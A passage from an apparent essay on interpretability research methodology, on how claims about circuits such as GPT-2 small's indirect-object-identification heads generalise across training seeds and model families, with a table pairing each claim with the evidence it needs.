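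It is also worth reporting which properties vary together. According to *Correlations in Ion Channel mRNA in Rhythmically Active Neurons*, the activity of channel genes in crab neurons varies up to fivefold, but certain pairs of genes rise and fall together, and which pairs do so depends on the type of neuron. Finding such patterns in trained networks will take more runs than most studies have. In the ten runs of Pythia-160M, for example, the number of heads needed for IOI has a correlation of 0.48 with the number needed for agreement, but this drops to 0.23 without the original run. For SAEs, *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends reporting feature stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error.

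These methods are hard to apply to the largest models, which developers rarely train twice. The available models are also not a random sample because, as Trott points out, people build them for particular research or commercial purposes. Ten seeds of Pythia-160M are a sample of what that recipe produces, so the formula for exceptions gives no margin of error for language models in general. Adding Llama and Qwen broadens the evidence but doesn't make the sample random.

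Biderman and colleagues propose studying the training process as well as finished models. Researchers would have to decide deliberately which differences count as noise. Averaging over seeds, for example, treats whatever is specific to a seed as noise. Success would mean predicting a model's properties before its training ends, then changing them during training, and eventually designing a training process that produces the desired ones. A general claim about mechanism would then be a prediction about models that nobody has trained yet.

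### Rewriting a claim about IOI

The claim "Heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 perform IOI" doesn't specify a model, a set of sentences or what "perform" means. The table replaces it with claims that generally increase in scope.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping these heads' outputs at the last position changes GPT-2 small's answer on over 90% of sentences from twelve templates | Interventions on a large sample of sentences | It worked on 90.5% of 2,048 pairs |
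| No smaller set of heads in GPT-2 small can do this | Tests of every head and every pair | None of the 144 heads or 10,296 pairs was enough |
| The three heads can do this for IOI sentences in general | New templates, extra names and longer sentences | Circuits for one version of a task often fail on another |
| Retrained versions of GPT-2 small also have a few heads that can do this | A new search in each of several runs | Two heads were enough in each of five runs |
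| English language models do IOI by detecting the repeated name and steering later heads away from it | Tests of each step in several runs of several model families | Researchers found these steps in GPT-2 small and several sizes of Pythia, but in only one run of each |
| Every network that can do IOI works this way | A proof that no other mechanism is possible | Small networks can solve a symbolic version with two heads in a single layer |

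Even within GPT-2 small, the claims need different amounts of evidence, because ruling out every smaller set takes many interventions. In the chat models that He and colleagues tested, ruling out single heads took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000.

The claim about retrained versions doesn't specify which heads are involved. Five successful runs are compatible with exceptions in up to 45% of runs, and these five used a different dataset from OpenAI's original. The claim about English language models also leaves out how many heads are involved but adds the steps of the algorithm, so patching a few heads at the last position can't establish it. The claim about every network is probably false, because heads in a single layer can't detect the repeated name and then pass that result to one another.

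Changing GPT-2 small's answers requires knowing the head numbers, but the description of the steps is more useful to someone with a different model because it suggests what to look for. A paper on GPT-2 small could report the head numbers as its result and offer the steps as a hypothesis for other researchers to test in new training runs.
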